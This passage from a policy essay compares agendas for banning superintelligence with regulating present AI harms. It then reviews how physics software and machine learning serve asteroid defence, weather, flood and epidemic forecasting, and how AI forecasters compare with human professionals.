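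Minab also shows why it is risky to support AI for "designing defences" without saying what that includes. A program that plans how to deflect an asteroid protects people from the impact. A program that finds security flaws helps a computer system's owner to fix them, but it also helps intruders to exploit them. Maven belongs to a defence department, and on 28 February it was helping to plan an attack. A warning about AI that exempts "defence" could exempt all three programs, so it would be better to name the hazard and say whether the software helps to choose human targets.

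### How far the two agendas conflict

People who want to ban superintelligence can accept all of this criticism and keep their priorities. They can reply that the sepsis program and the Minab strike were grave failures, but ones that humanity can survive and that ordinary regulation exists to address. A hospital can withdraw a program, a regulator can demand better tests, and an army can connect its databases. Extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake, which is why Soares and Aguirre want to prevent superintelligence.

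This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it assumes that someone corrects the survivable failures. So far the Pentagon has not published what went wrong. The reply is also weaker for biology. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at a third of the risk from AI, and a specialised model could add to the pandemic risk. Anyone who wants to ban superintelligence because extinction is irreversible has the same reason to want strict controls on the most dangerous biological models.

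Narayanan and Kapoor think that the agendas conflict more deeply. Preventing a superintelligence, they argue, means putting AI under central control, whereas protecting people from one another means spreading power and defensive tools widely. "The tension is inescapable", they write. Their own list of policies suggests that it is limited to a few of them:

| Policy | Harm by people and organisations | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
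| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency rules, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Stronger cybersecurity and protection of critical infrastructure | Helps | Helps |
| Openly released models and competition between developers | Helps, by spreading defences | Makes control harder |
| Licences that limit who may build powerful models | Hurts, by concentrating the market | May help |

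Conflict arises only in the last two rows. Narayanan and Kapoor direct much of their criticism of licensing at rules that leave powerful AI in a few hands, where one leak or flaw affects everyone. This criticism doesn't apply in the same way to a ban on superintelligence, which would give it to nobody, but their doubts about enforcement still do. They expect training to become cheaper and governments to need increasingly draconian measures. Miotti makes a similar prediction about computing resources, but concludes that governments should act sooner. *AI is not normal technology* agrees that defenders need powerful AI, but argues that this is because the technology is abnormal.

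Their case against drastic intervention does not extend to measures on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs, as a review on the legal site Jotwell notes. In November 2025, the two authors and the *AI 2027* group published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, although they still disagreed about how radically AI would change the world within a decade.

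In American politics in 2026, concern about superintelligence and concern about AI already in use don't seem to crowd each other out. Within two weeks of the Minab strike, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon about it, and the House members asked specifically about Maven. In November, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence. Congress lacked an answer on Minab, and fewer warnings about superintelligence would not have produced one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mostly blame a slow and obstructed federal government for the lack of progress. In May 2026 they could not point to any concrete federal action, even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support.

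## Asteroids: what specialised software does and what it leaves undone

Asteroid defence is the most favourable test of whether specialised software can protect people without general AI. Physicists can calculate an asteroid's path very accurately, and the asteroid doesn't change course when people prepare for it. In 2022 NASA showed that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's orbit. The software for predicting impacts is already excellent, and most of it doesn't use machine learning. The harder problems are observing faint asteroids long enough to measure their orbits, and getting a spacecraft to a dangerous one in time.

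### From a moving dot to a probability

A survey telescope photographs the same part of the sky several times in a night. The stars keep their positions relative to one another, so software can remove them and link the moving dots into short tracks. Observatories send the positions of these dots to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts. According to NASA, the center checks the positions and lists possible near-Earth objects on a public page so that professionals and amateurs can look for them again.

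Next, a program fits an orbit. Six numbers describe the orbit, three for the asteroid's position at a chosen moment and three for its velocity. The program starts with a rough guess, calculates where the asteroid should have appeared in each image, and adjusts the six numbers until the sum of the squared differences between the calculated and measured positions is as small as possible. Astronomers have used this method, called least squares, for about 200 years.

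No measurement is exact, so many slightly different orbits fit the data almost equally well. An impact-monitoring program samples these orbits, projects each one forward under the gravity of the Sun and the planets, and calculates the share that hit the Earth. If the sampled orbits are equally likely and 31 in 1,000 hit, the chance of impact is 3.1%.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs two such programs. Scout assesses objects that astronomers have only just spotted. A few positions from one night fit a huge range of orbits, so Scout tries many combinations of distance and speed and checks whether any of them lead to an imminent impact. Once an object has a confirmed orbit, Sentry takes over and searches the next hundred years for possible impacts. Both programs rely on physics and sampling. The European Space Agency (ESA) and a group in Italy run their own equivalents of Sentry,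 called Aegis and NEODyS, so a mistake in one program is likely to show up as a disagreement with the others.

### 2024 YR4, from discovery to all-clear

Asteroid 2024 YR4, which Narayanan and Kapoor chose as their example of a speculative risk, was a test of these systems. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych 2025), a review for NASA, describes how a 50-centimetre telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon. Telescopes in Arizona and Australia confirmed it within hours, as did an independent astronomer in Japan with a 26-centimetre reflector. The Minor Planet Center's software named it automatically, as it now does for about half of all new discoveries. Sentry, Aegis and NEODyS each calculated about a 0.05% chance of an impact on 22 December 2032, and their figures differed by less than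 20%.

The odds then climbed for seven weeks. On 27 January they passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) has to issue a warning, according to slides by JPL's Davide Farnocchia (*Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, 2025). On 18 February they reached 3.1%, the highest figure NASA has recorded for an object of this size or larger (*Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8%. On 19 February, observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the odds (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*). By 23 February they were down to 0.004%, and IAWN closed the alert (IAWN, 2025).

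The odds of an impact can rise alarmingly for weeks even when the asteroid is going to miss, as B612 Foundation's *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* explains. New observations shrink the region where the asteroid might be, and the Earth takes up a larger share of that region as long as it is still inside. The odds collapse only when the region has shrunk enough to exclude the Earth.

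The Moon makes a good worked example, because it remained a possible target after the Earth was safe. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give the figures. In the spring of 2025, the best estimate was that the asteroid would pass 269,000 km to one side of the Earth, measured along a particular line, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if it passed between 257,870 and 260,500 km. If the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of hitting the Moon is

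P = Φ(11,130 / σ) − Φ(8,500 / σ)

where 11,130 and 8,500 km are the distances from the best estimate to the two edges of the target, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. For σ = 23,000 km this gives 4.2%, very close to NASA's figure of 4.3%. The other rows show how the odds would have changed if better measurements had reduced the uncertainty without moving the best estimate:

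| Standard deviation | Chance of hitting the Moon |
| --- | --- |
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 11,500 km | 6.3% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

*Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) calculates that an impact on the Moon would have released as much energy as 6.5 million tonnes of TNT and dug a crater about a kilometre wide, and some of the debris could have threatened satellites. But the asteroid had gone out of view of ground-based telescopes in March 2025 and would not be visible to them again until 2028.

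De Wit and his co-authors used the James Webb Space Telescope to rule out a lunar impact. It observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, when the asteroid was about 25 times too faint for any telescope on the ground. Some of the images contained only two usable reference stars, and the standard processing deleted the bright centres of the star trails along with the cosmic rays, so the astronomers made a second set of images with two processing steps switched off. Three groups then measured the asteroid's position with different methods and got matching results. The new fit put the asteroid at 280,610 km, give or take 720 km, which leaves the edge of the Moon about 28 standard deviations away. The asteroid will pass 21,200 km above the lunar surface, according to NASA (2026). Sentry also finds no possible Earth impact in the next hundred years.

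The calculated orbit had hardly changed. The new position was only half a standard deviation from the old prediction, so the software had correctly estimated both the asteroid's position and the uncertainty. Astronomers lacked observations, and they would have had even fewer of a smaller asteroid. De Wit and colleagues consider an imaginary ten-metre asteroid on the same orbit. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, while its chance of hitting the Earth was still above 1%, and without Webb astronomers could not have resolved the odds.

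Such cases will probably become more common. Farnocchia estimates that an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 hits the Earth about once in 5,000 years, so an alert at 1% should come about once in 50 years. But Borzych expects the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope due to launch no earlier than autumn 2027, to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers do now. Many will be small, and astronomers will have to decide quickly which ones to look at again.

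### Where machine learning helps

Machine learning is useful in the early stages of asteroid tracking, when there are too many images for people to search and too few recorded positions of an asteroid for classical methods to work.

TESS, a NASA telescope that looks for planets around other stars, also photographs many thousands of asteroids, most of them too faint to stand out in a single image. Software usually finds these by guessing an asteroid's speed and direction, shifting each image to match, and adding the images together. If the guess is right, the asteroid's light adds up in one place while the stars blur. Adding 64 images makes the asteroid stand out eight times as clearly from the noise, because the improvement grows with the square root of the number of images. But the software has to try each speed and direction separately, and it can miss an asteroid that moves unusually fast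 or appears to change direction.

Powell, Martinez-Palomera and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Agnostic Asteroid Detection in TESS with Deep Learning*, trained a neural network that doesn't need a guess at the asteroid's trajectory. It takes in 64 consecutive images, each 64 pixels square, covering 32 hours, and returns the probability that each pixel in each image contains an asteroid. Because the network processes time as a third dimension, it can learn to recognise motion. The first version was a U-Net, a design from medical imaging that compresses an image and then rebuilds it as a map of the object of interest. It performed poorly, so the researchers joined two U-Nets into a "W-Net". They also rotated the training images to stop the network from relying on the direction of motion, which is nearly the same for most asteroids in TESS images.

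To label the training data, the researchers used JPL's orbit database to calculate where known asteroids should appear, which gave them about 400,000 tracks over two years. The network's training therefore depends on the older physics software. The network may be more useful for planetary defence on other telescopes, since TESS can't detect objects much fainter than magnitude 21 and most of the asteroids in its images stay in the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter. Powell and colleagues suggest NEO Surveyor, which NASA designed to look for dangerous asteroids.

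Once astronomers have a track, they need a rough orbit to know where to point a telescope the following night. Images show an asteroid's direction but not its distance, so a slow object nearby can look like a fast one further away. Three positions from a single night give four of the six numbers that define the orbit, but not the distance or the speed towards or away from the observer.

Geroni, Paoli and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of Neural Networks approaches for Initial Orbit Determination*, trained two networks to estimate those two numbers. Their data consisted of 568,127 one-night tracks from 39,031 real near-Earth objects. They kept all the tracks of any one asteroid together, in either the training data or the test data, so that a network could not score well just by having seen the asteroid before. The first network learned only to match the known answers. The second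 also lost marks during training for violating the equation of motion. These are the results for 56,773 test tracks:

| Method | Tracks with an answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained with physics | All | 85.1% of answers physically possible |
| Network trained on data alone | All | 76.5% of answers physically possible |
| Gauss's method | 45.0% | About nine in ten answers place the asteroid falsely close to the observer |
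| Laplace's method | 47.3% | About nine in ten answers place the asteroid falsely close to the observer |

The classical methods gave a useful answer for only about 5% of the tracks. The network's 85.1% is the share of its answers that produce a physically possible orbit. This doesn't measure accuracy, because a wide range of distances is possible after one night. The network also gives an answer for every track, including the 15% for which its answer is impossible. Training with physics helped most with fast, nearby objects, which are the most urgent, but it also made the worst errors larger.

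A more serious limitation for planetary defence is that Geroni and colleagues treat the observer as if they were at the centre of the Earth. This works well except during extremely close approaches, including that of an asteroid about to hit. Scout would also be harder to outperform than Gauss. An impact probability depends on the whole range of possible orbits, which Scout searches, whereas the networks produce one estimate with a margin of error. The networks look most useful for deciding which of the night's discoveries to observe again before they are lost.

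### Classifiers that relearn a rule

Some studies report much higher scores for a different task, labelling asteroids as "hazardous". Chandra (2025), in *Enhanced Predictive Modeling for Hazardous Near-Earth Object Detection*, trained several programs on NASA data about 4,687 asteroids, 755 of them with that label. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It made 16 mistakes, an accuracy of 99.7%.

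The label comes from a rule, however. Astronomers call an asteroid "potentially hazardous" if its orbit comes within 0.05 astronomical units (about 7.5 million km) of the Earth's orbit and its absolute magnitude, a measure of intrinsic brightness, is 22 or brighter. A magnitude of 22 corresponds to a diameter of about 140 metres. Chandra's inputs include the absolute magnitude and the size, shape and orientation of the orbit, which are enough to calculate the distance between the two orbits. Bora, Kushvah and Saha (2026) report in *Long-Term Dynamical Evolution and Ejection of Near-Earth Asteroids* that other classifiers use both defining quantities directly. With those two numbers, a single line of code could apply the rule and label every asteroid correctly.

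Chandra's other scores fit this explanation. In one comparison, a single decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no thresholds, scored 99.6%, matching the more elaborate methods. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is less suited to a rule with two cut-offs, scored 94.9%. A program that labelled every asteroid harmless would have scored 83.9%.

Even perfect accuracy at this task would give little protection, because the label does not measure an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth. Star Walk's *Dangerous Asteroid 2024 YR4* notes that 2024 YR4, at about 60 metres across, was too small to qualify as hazardous. A flawless classifier would have labelled it "not hazardous" even when its estimated chance of impact reached 3.1%.

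Bora and colleagues use machine learning to predict which asteroids will leave the solar system within a million years, because simulating so many orbits for so long takes a lot of computing. But near-Earth orbits are chaotic, so a small error typically grows almost threefold every 100 to 200 years. The researchers therefore treat their results as statistics about groups of asteroids. More capable AI would face the same limit, since no program can recover information that the measurements don't contain.

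### How hard it is to push an asteroid

In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither was a threat to Earth. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 33 minutes. It also threw out rock, which pushed the asteroid in the opposite direction, like a rocket's exhaust. Engineers describe this extra push with a factor β, the total momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brings.

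Moving an asteroid out of the Earth's way takes a surprisingly small change in speed. If a spacecraft speeds the asteroid up slightly along its path, the asteroid enters a slightly larger orbit and takes longer to go round. On a nearly circular orbit, a 1% increase in speed makes each circuit about 3% longer. The asteroid therefore arrives late, and the delay grows with every circuit:

shift ≈ 3 × speed change × time

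To turn a direct hit into a miss, the shift has to be at least the Earth's radius, about 6.37 million metres. Ten years is about 316 million seconds, so the asteroid's speed has to change by 6.37 million ÷ (3 × 316 million) = 0.0067 metres per second, or about 0.7 centimetres per second. The asteroid itself travels at tens of kilometres per second. Engineers would aim for a larger change, partly because the Earth's gravity pulls in asteroids that would otherwise just miss.

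The spacecraft's mass equals the asteroid's mass times the speed change, divided by the product of β and the crash speed. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) uses a β of 3, within the range measured for DART, and a mass of 290,000 tonnes for 2024 YR4. The table below adds an assumed crash speed of 10 km per second along the asteroid's path. A 300-metre asteroid with the same density as 2024 YR4 has 125 times its mass.

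| Time between crash and expected impact | Speed change needed | Spacecraft for a 60-metre asteroid | Spacecraft for a 300-metre asteroid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 0.3 cm/s | 33 kg | 4 tonnes |
| 10 years | 0.7 cm/s | 65 kg | 8 tonnes |
| 5 years | 1.3 cm/s | 130 kg | 16 tonnes |
| 2 years | 3.4 cm/s | 330 kg | 41 tonnes |

The figures are rough, especially in the last row, because the formula works best over several orbits. A hard push might also break a small asteroid apart. But the table shows how much warning time matters. With 20 years' warning, a single large rocket could probably deflect the 300-metre asteroid, while with two years it would take a fleet of rockets or a nuclear explosive.

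For 2024 YR4, timing would have been a bigger problem than the spacecraft's mass. The feasibility study finds that a spacecraft of tens to hundreds of kilograms, launched in late 2027 or most of 2028, could have moved the asteroid by 1,000 km before 2032. That is less than a sixth of the Earth's radius, so deflecting an asteroid headed for the centre of the Earth would have required more than six times the mass, which is still feasible. But astronomers did not expect to see the asteroid from the ground again until 2028, and *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for it in images from 2016, calls that too late to prepare a deflection mission. If the chance of an Earth impact had stayed at 3%, governments would have had to start building a spacecraft before they knew whether they needed one.

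NASA is rehearsing a similar decision for the 2027 Planetary Defense Conference, with an imaginary asteroid called 2026 PDC27. In NASA's published scenario, dated 1 August 2026, the asteroid is about 82 metres across and has a 19% chance of hitting the Earth on 10 July 2038. NASA's program combined 5,000 possible versions of the asteroid with 5,000 possible orbits and calculated the blast, heat and waves for each of the 25 million cases.

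In half of the cases where the asteroid hits, it does no serious damage to any populated area. An impact affects 26,400 people on average, with a 5.2% chance of affecting more than 100,000 and a 0.3% chance of affecting more than a million. Since the chance of an impact is 19%, the overall chance of a disaster that affects more than 100,000 people is about 1%.

The simulation can't determine whether a 1% chance justifies the cost of a space mission, but it can help officials decide whether to wait. Large telescopes will be able to see the imaginary asteroid again from December 2026 to August 2027, and they will most likely show that it is going to miss. If officials wait a year for those results and the spacecraft hits the asteroid in 2033 instead of 2032, the push will have about five years to take effect instead of six, so it must be about 20% larger. That seems a small drawback for finding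 out whether the mission is necessary.

### What general AI would add

Borzych credits the success with 2024 YR4 to technology and institutions built up over decades. At least 63 observatories and other assets published more than 500 observations. Most of the problems were organisational or bad luck. Wildfires destroyed the homes of 150 JPL staff and forced the laboratory to shut down a server. The astronomers whose telescope had found the asteroid did not learn that its risk level had risen until mid-January, when a search for it in older images began. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) recommends faster sharing of information between centres and routine checks for lunar impacts, neither of which requires a new kind of AI.

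A general model could still write and check analysis software, search archives for early images of a new asteroid, or draft the warnings that agencies send to one another. Engineers could also use one to design a mission, as in the example at the start of this report, but there is no well-known case of a general model designing a real deflection mission. The feasibility study for 2024 YR4 needed only a few equations and a systematic search through launch and arrival dates, which ordinary software does well.

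Barnett and colleagues would reply that general AI helps by building things faster. Suppose that astronomers discover an asteroid ten years before impact and that a mission takes five years to build and fly. The push then has five years to take effect and must be 1.3 cm per second. If general AI cut the preparation to three years, the push would have seven years to take effect and could be 1.0 cm per second. Launching two copies of the spacecraft would help more, because it would halve the push that each has to deliver. Discovering the asteroid ten years earlier would cut the required push by two thirds, and for that astronomers mainly need telescopes like NEO Surveyor.

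General AI would help most against a large object discovered only a year or two before impact, such as a comet from the outer solar system. Deflecting it would require many tonnes of spacecraft almost immediately, and a superintelligence might build them faster than people could or think of a better method. A ban would give up that possibility. But by Ord's estimates, asteroids and comets together pose only about a hundred-thousandth of the risk that AI does, and objects discovered this late account for only part of the asteroid and comet risk.

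## Weather, floods and world events: whether specialised models stay separate from general ones

An asteroid's path depends almost entirely on gravity, so the software that predicts it needs to model little else. Few other hazards depend on so little. A flood depends on rain, soil and dams, an epidemic depends partly on whether people stay at home, and a war can depend on almost anything. The more factors a prediction depends on, the more a forecaster gains from a system with broad knowledge, so whether specialised models stay separate from general ones may vary by hazard.

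| Prediction | What it depends on | What forecasters mostly use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid impact | Gravity and the asteroid's measured positions | Physics software |
| Weather | Atmosphere, oceans and land surface | Physics software and specialised neural networks |
| River flood | Weather, terrain, soil and dams | Physics software and specialised neural networks |
| Epidemic | The disease, and how people and governments react | Specialised statistical models, with some trials of language models |
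| War, election or new law | Almost anything people do | Human judgement and, increasingly, general language models |

### How a learned weather model works

Conventional forecasting begins with an "analysis", an estimate of the atmosphere's current state that combines observations with a recent forecast. A supercomputer then solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to predict how that state will change. A learned model usually starts from the same analysis but replaces the equations with a neural network.

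Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe how this works in the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts many countries rely on. During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and learns to predict it at the next. To forecast further ahead, AIFS repeatedly uses its own prediction as the next starting point. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, and an error in an early step carries over into later ones.

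The training data are reconstructions of past weather: 38 years from an archive called ERA5 and eight years of ECMWF's own analyses. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, has 229 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, a 2020 language model that is weak by current standards, had 175 billion, more than 700 times as many.

Early learned models were bad at extremes because developers usually trained them to minimise squared error. If a storm is equally likely to drop 100 mm of rain on a valley or to miss it, a forecast of 50 mm has the lowest expected squared error, 2,500, against 5,000 for a forecast that picks 0 or 100 mm at random. Training therefore rewards the network for predicting 50 mm, even though the valley will get either 100 mm or none. Across a whole map, this smooths out the storms.

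AIFS ENS makes many forecasts, each with different random noise, and its developers train it with a score that gives credit for realistic variety. In simplified form, for two forecasts *x*₁ and *x*₂ and an observed value *y*, the score is

½(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) − ½|*x*₁ − *x*₂|

and lower is better. The first part measures how far the forecasts are from the truth, and the second subtracts half the distance between them. In the valley, two forecasts of 50 mm score 50. Two forecasts that each pick 0 or 100 mm at random score 50 − 25 = 25 on average. The network now does better by producing storms and dry days in the right proportions.

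Google DeepMind's GenCast gets realistic variety by another method, diffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a weather map. GenCast therefore runs its network many times for each forecast step, whereas AIFS ENS runs its network once.

### Results and weaknesses

ECMWF has run AIFS alongside its physics-based system since 2025. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the single-forecast version gains 12 to 24 hours of lead time in the Northern Hemisphere, so its six-day forecast is about as good as the older system's forecast for five to five and a half days. Lang and Magnusson report that the AIFS ensemble is up to 25% more accurate than the physics-based ensemble for conditions well above the ground. It also predicts surface temperature better, but surface wind less well.

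ECMWF (2026) announced that a second version of AIFS went live on 12 May 2026. It also predicts ocean waves, and *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports errors in wave height about 10% smaller than those of the physics-based system. ECMWF also runs experimental forecasts for up to six weeks ahead, which match the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth, according to its *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). The model behind these forecasts moves forward a day at a time, which cuts the number of steps to a quarter and gives errors less chance to build up.

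Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024) that GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 comparisons. GenCast's successor, WeatherNext 2, followed in November 2025.

Microsoft's Aurora is the broadest of these models. In *A foundation model for the Earth system*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025) describe training it first on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, and then separately on tasks such as air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks. It beat the existing forecasts on 74% of the air pollution measures and 86% of the wave measures. ECMWF ran Aurora experimentally until the May 2026 upgrade, when it stopped running several outside models (ECMWF, 2026).

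The most closely watched results are for hurricanes. ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026) summarises a paper in *Nature* reporting that the cyclone version of WeatherNext makes three-day forecasts about as accurate as older models' two-day forecasts. It was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms. Its 28 km grid squares are much too large to show a hurricane's core properly, and researchers only partly understand why it still predicts wind speeds so well.

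Some headlines about the 2025 hurricane season exaggerated the lead of Google's weather model. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports preliminary figures for Atlantic storm position five days ahead. Google's model had an average error of 165 nautical miles (306 km), against 360 for the main American physics model. But the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts had an average error of 162, so most of that gap reflects how poorly the American model did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), of the center and a partner institute, found in their *Forecast Verification Report* that Google's model was slightly better than the official Atlantic forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it did best from two to five days ahead.

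Google's model has done even better in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of official forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that in October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana. Google's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

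Wind speed is harder to forecast than a storm's track. Google's model roughly equals the official intensity forecasts, and a program that blends several models and corrects their usual errors has done better than both this year. AIFS predicts tracks well, but its intensity forecasts are less accurate than assuming the average behaviour of past storms. In August, ECMWF added a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble that professionals prefer.

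Hurricanes are most dangerous when they strengthen rapidly just before landfall, and the evidence on how well AI models predict this is mixed. About three days before Hurricane Melissa devastated Jamaica in October 2025, Google's model gave forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would intensify quickly, according to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025). Both the National Hurricane Center and Google pointed out that a single storm proves little. Cangialosi and colleagues found that, over the whole season, the official forecasts predicted rapid intensification better than the models did.

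Record-breaking weather is a problem for any system that learns from the past. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that three leading learned models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and that ECMWF's physics-based model did better. Those were older models that make a single smooth forecast, so the newer ensembles may have narrowed the gap. In one of Lang and Magnusson's examples, up to 446 mm of rain fell on the southern Alps in a day in April 2025. AIFS ENS and the physics-based ensemble both predicted too little, and AIFS ENS was further off, probably because its grid is about three times as coarse. In another example, from two weeks later, AIFS ENS forecast a French heatwave more accurately than the physics-based ensemble.

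Forecasters also have to decide how much to trust a sudden change in a model's prediction. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted track jumped about while the official forecast shifted steadily east. An emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate an island may prefer the steadier forecast even if it is slightly less accurate.

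None of these models needed to learn anything beyond the Earth's physical systems, though breadth helped within that field. Google forecasts hurricanes with the same model it uses for everyday forecasts, according to its researcher Ferran Alet in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). That model predicts storm tracks better than the physics programs that agencies built for hurricanes. A model of the whole atmosphere is still narrow by any definition that would matter to a ban, because it can't answer questions about hurricanes, write programs or deceive anyone.

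Learned weather models depend heavily on other specialised systems. When ECMWF changed how it produces its analysis, temperature errors in the first version of AIFS grew by up to 20% until the developers retrained it, according to Clare and colleagues. Jacobs explains in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the American weather agency NOAA also credits much of the skill of its AI models to analyses from the older physics programs. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental model that predicts directly from observations, without an analysis. This would reduce the dependence on physics software without creating a dependence on general AI.

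### Floods and epidemics

In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) at Google trained a neural network on records from 5,680 river gauges to predict a river's flow from weather data and facts about the land, such as slope and soil. Most rivers have no gauge, so the researchers tested the network on rivers whose records they had kept out of the training data. Its predictions of extreme floods five days ahead were at least as reliable as the same-day estimates of the leading European system for global flood warnings.

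The network does one job and would be hard to adapt to another. Its limits come mostly from its inputs. If the rainfall forecast is wrong, the flood forecast will be too, and more data about slopes won't help predict when a dam operator will open the gates.

Human decisions like that matter much more in an epidemic. A model that works only from past case numbers cannot predict a school closure or a new variant. In *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewrote hospital figures, public health policies and reports on new variants as text. They then trained versions of Meta's Llama 2, a language model, to predict whether Covid hospitalisations in each American state would rise or fall, and how sharply. In tests covering all 50 states over 19 months, these versions did better than existing models. One advantage of using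 text is that officials can describe a variant's infectiousness before there are enough cases to affect the statistics.

Broad knowledge becomes useful as soon as a forecast depends on what people do. A specialised model could still make the forecast, with policies as numerical inputs, if somebody with broad knowledge decided which policies to include. But for these forecasts, unlike for weather forecasts, some researchers have found it useful to start from a general system.

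### General models as forecasters of world events

General systems are now the usual choice for forecasting wars, elections and policy, though some specialised models exist. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run one called VIEWS, which predicts how many people will die in armed conflict in each country each month. It works because researchers have counted conflict deaths for decades. It cannot predict whether two governments will sign a ceasefire by September. Questions of that kind come up once, in their own wording, with no table of past cases from which a model could learn.

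Language models can attempt questions about world events because they can read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's agent interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The agent can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. No developer could have listed in advance all the subjects such a system would need.

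On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had predicted, for example, whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread, and what crude oil would cost.

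Jeffrey Liang, a hobbyist in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for about $2,000. It beat four companies that had together raised more than $15 million. The result suggests that most of the ability was already in the general models that Liang and the companies could all rent, though Liang may be unusually talented or lucky.

The human entrants in the Cup are not necessarily the world's best, so a separate comparison with hand-picked professionals is more informative. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten Metaculus professionals with a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

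100 × ln(*b* / *p*)

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 72%, the bots score about −10.5. The last column below converts each season's average score as if every question were of this type:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Probability that the bots gave to the true outcome, compared with the professionals |
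| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The difference between the two teams in the summer of 2026 was not statistically significant. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

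The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion with its own test in July, described in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events. However, the institute had last collected their predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. It says that language models have not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while a disciplined person can ignore the noise. It also cites a large lead for professional forecasters at Metaculus. They had that lead until the middle of 2025, but Wilson's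 figures show that it has gone.

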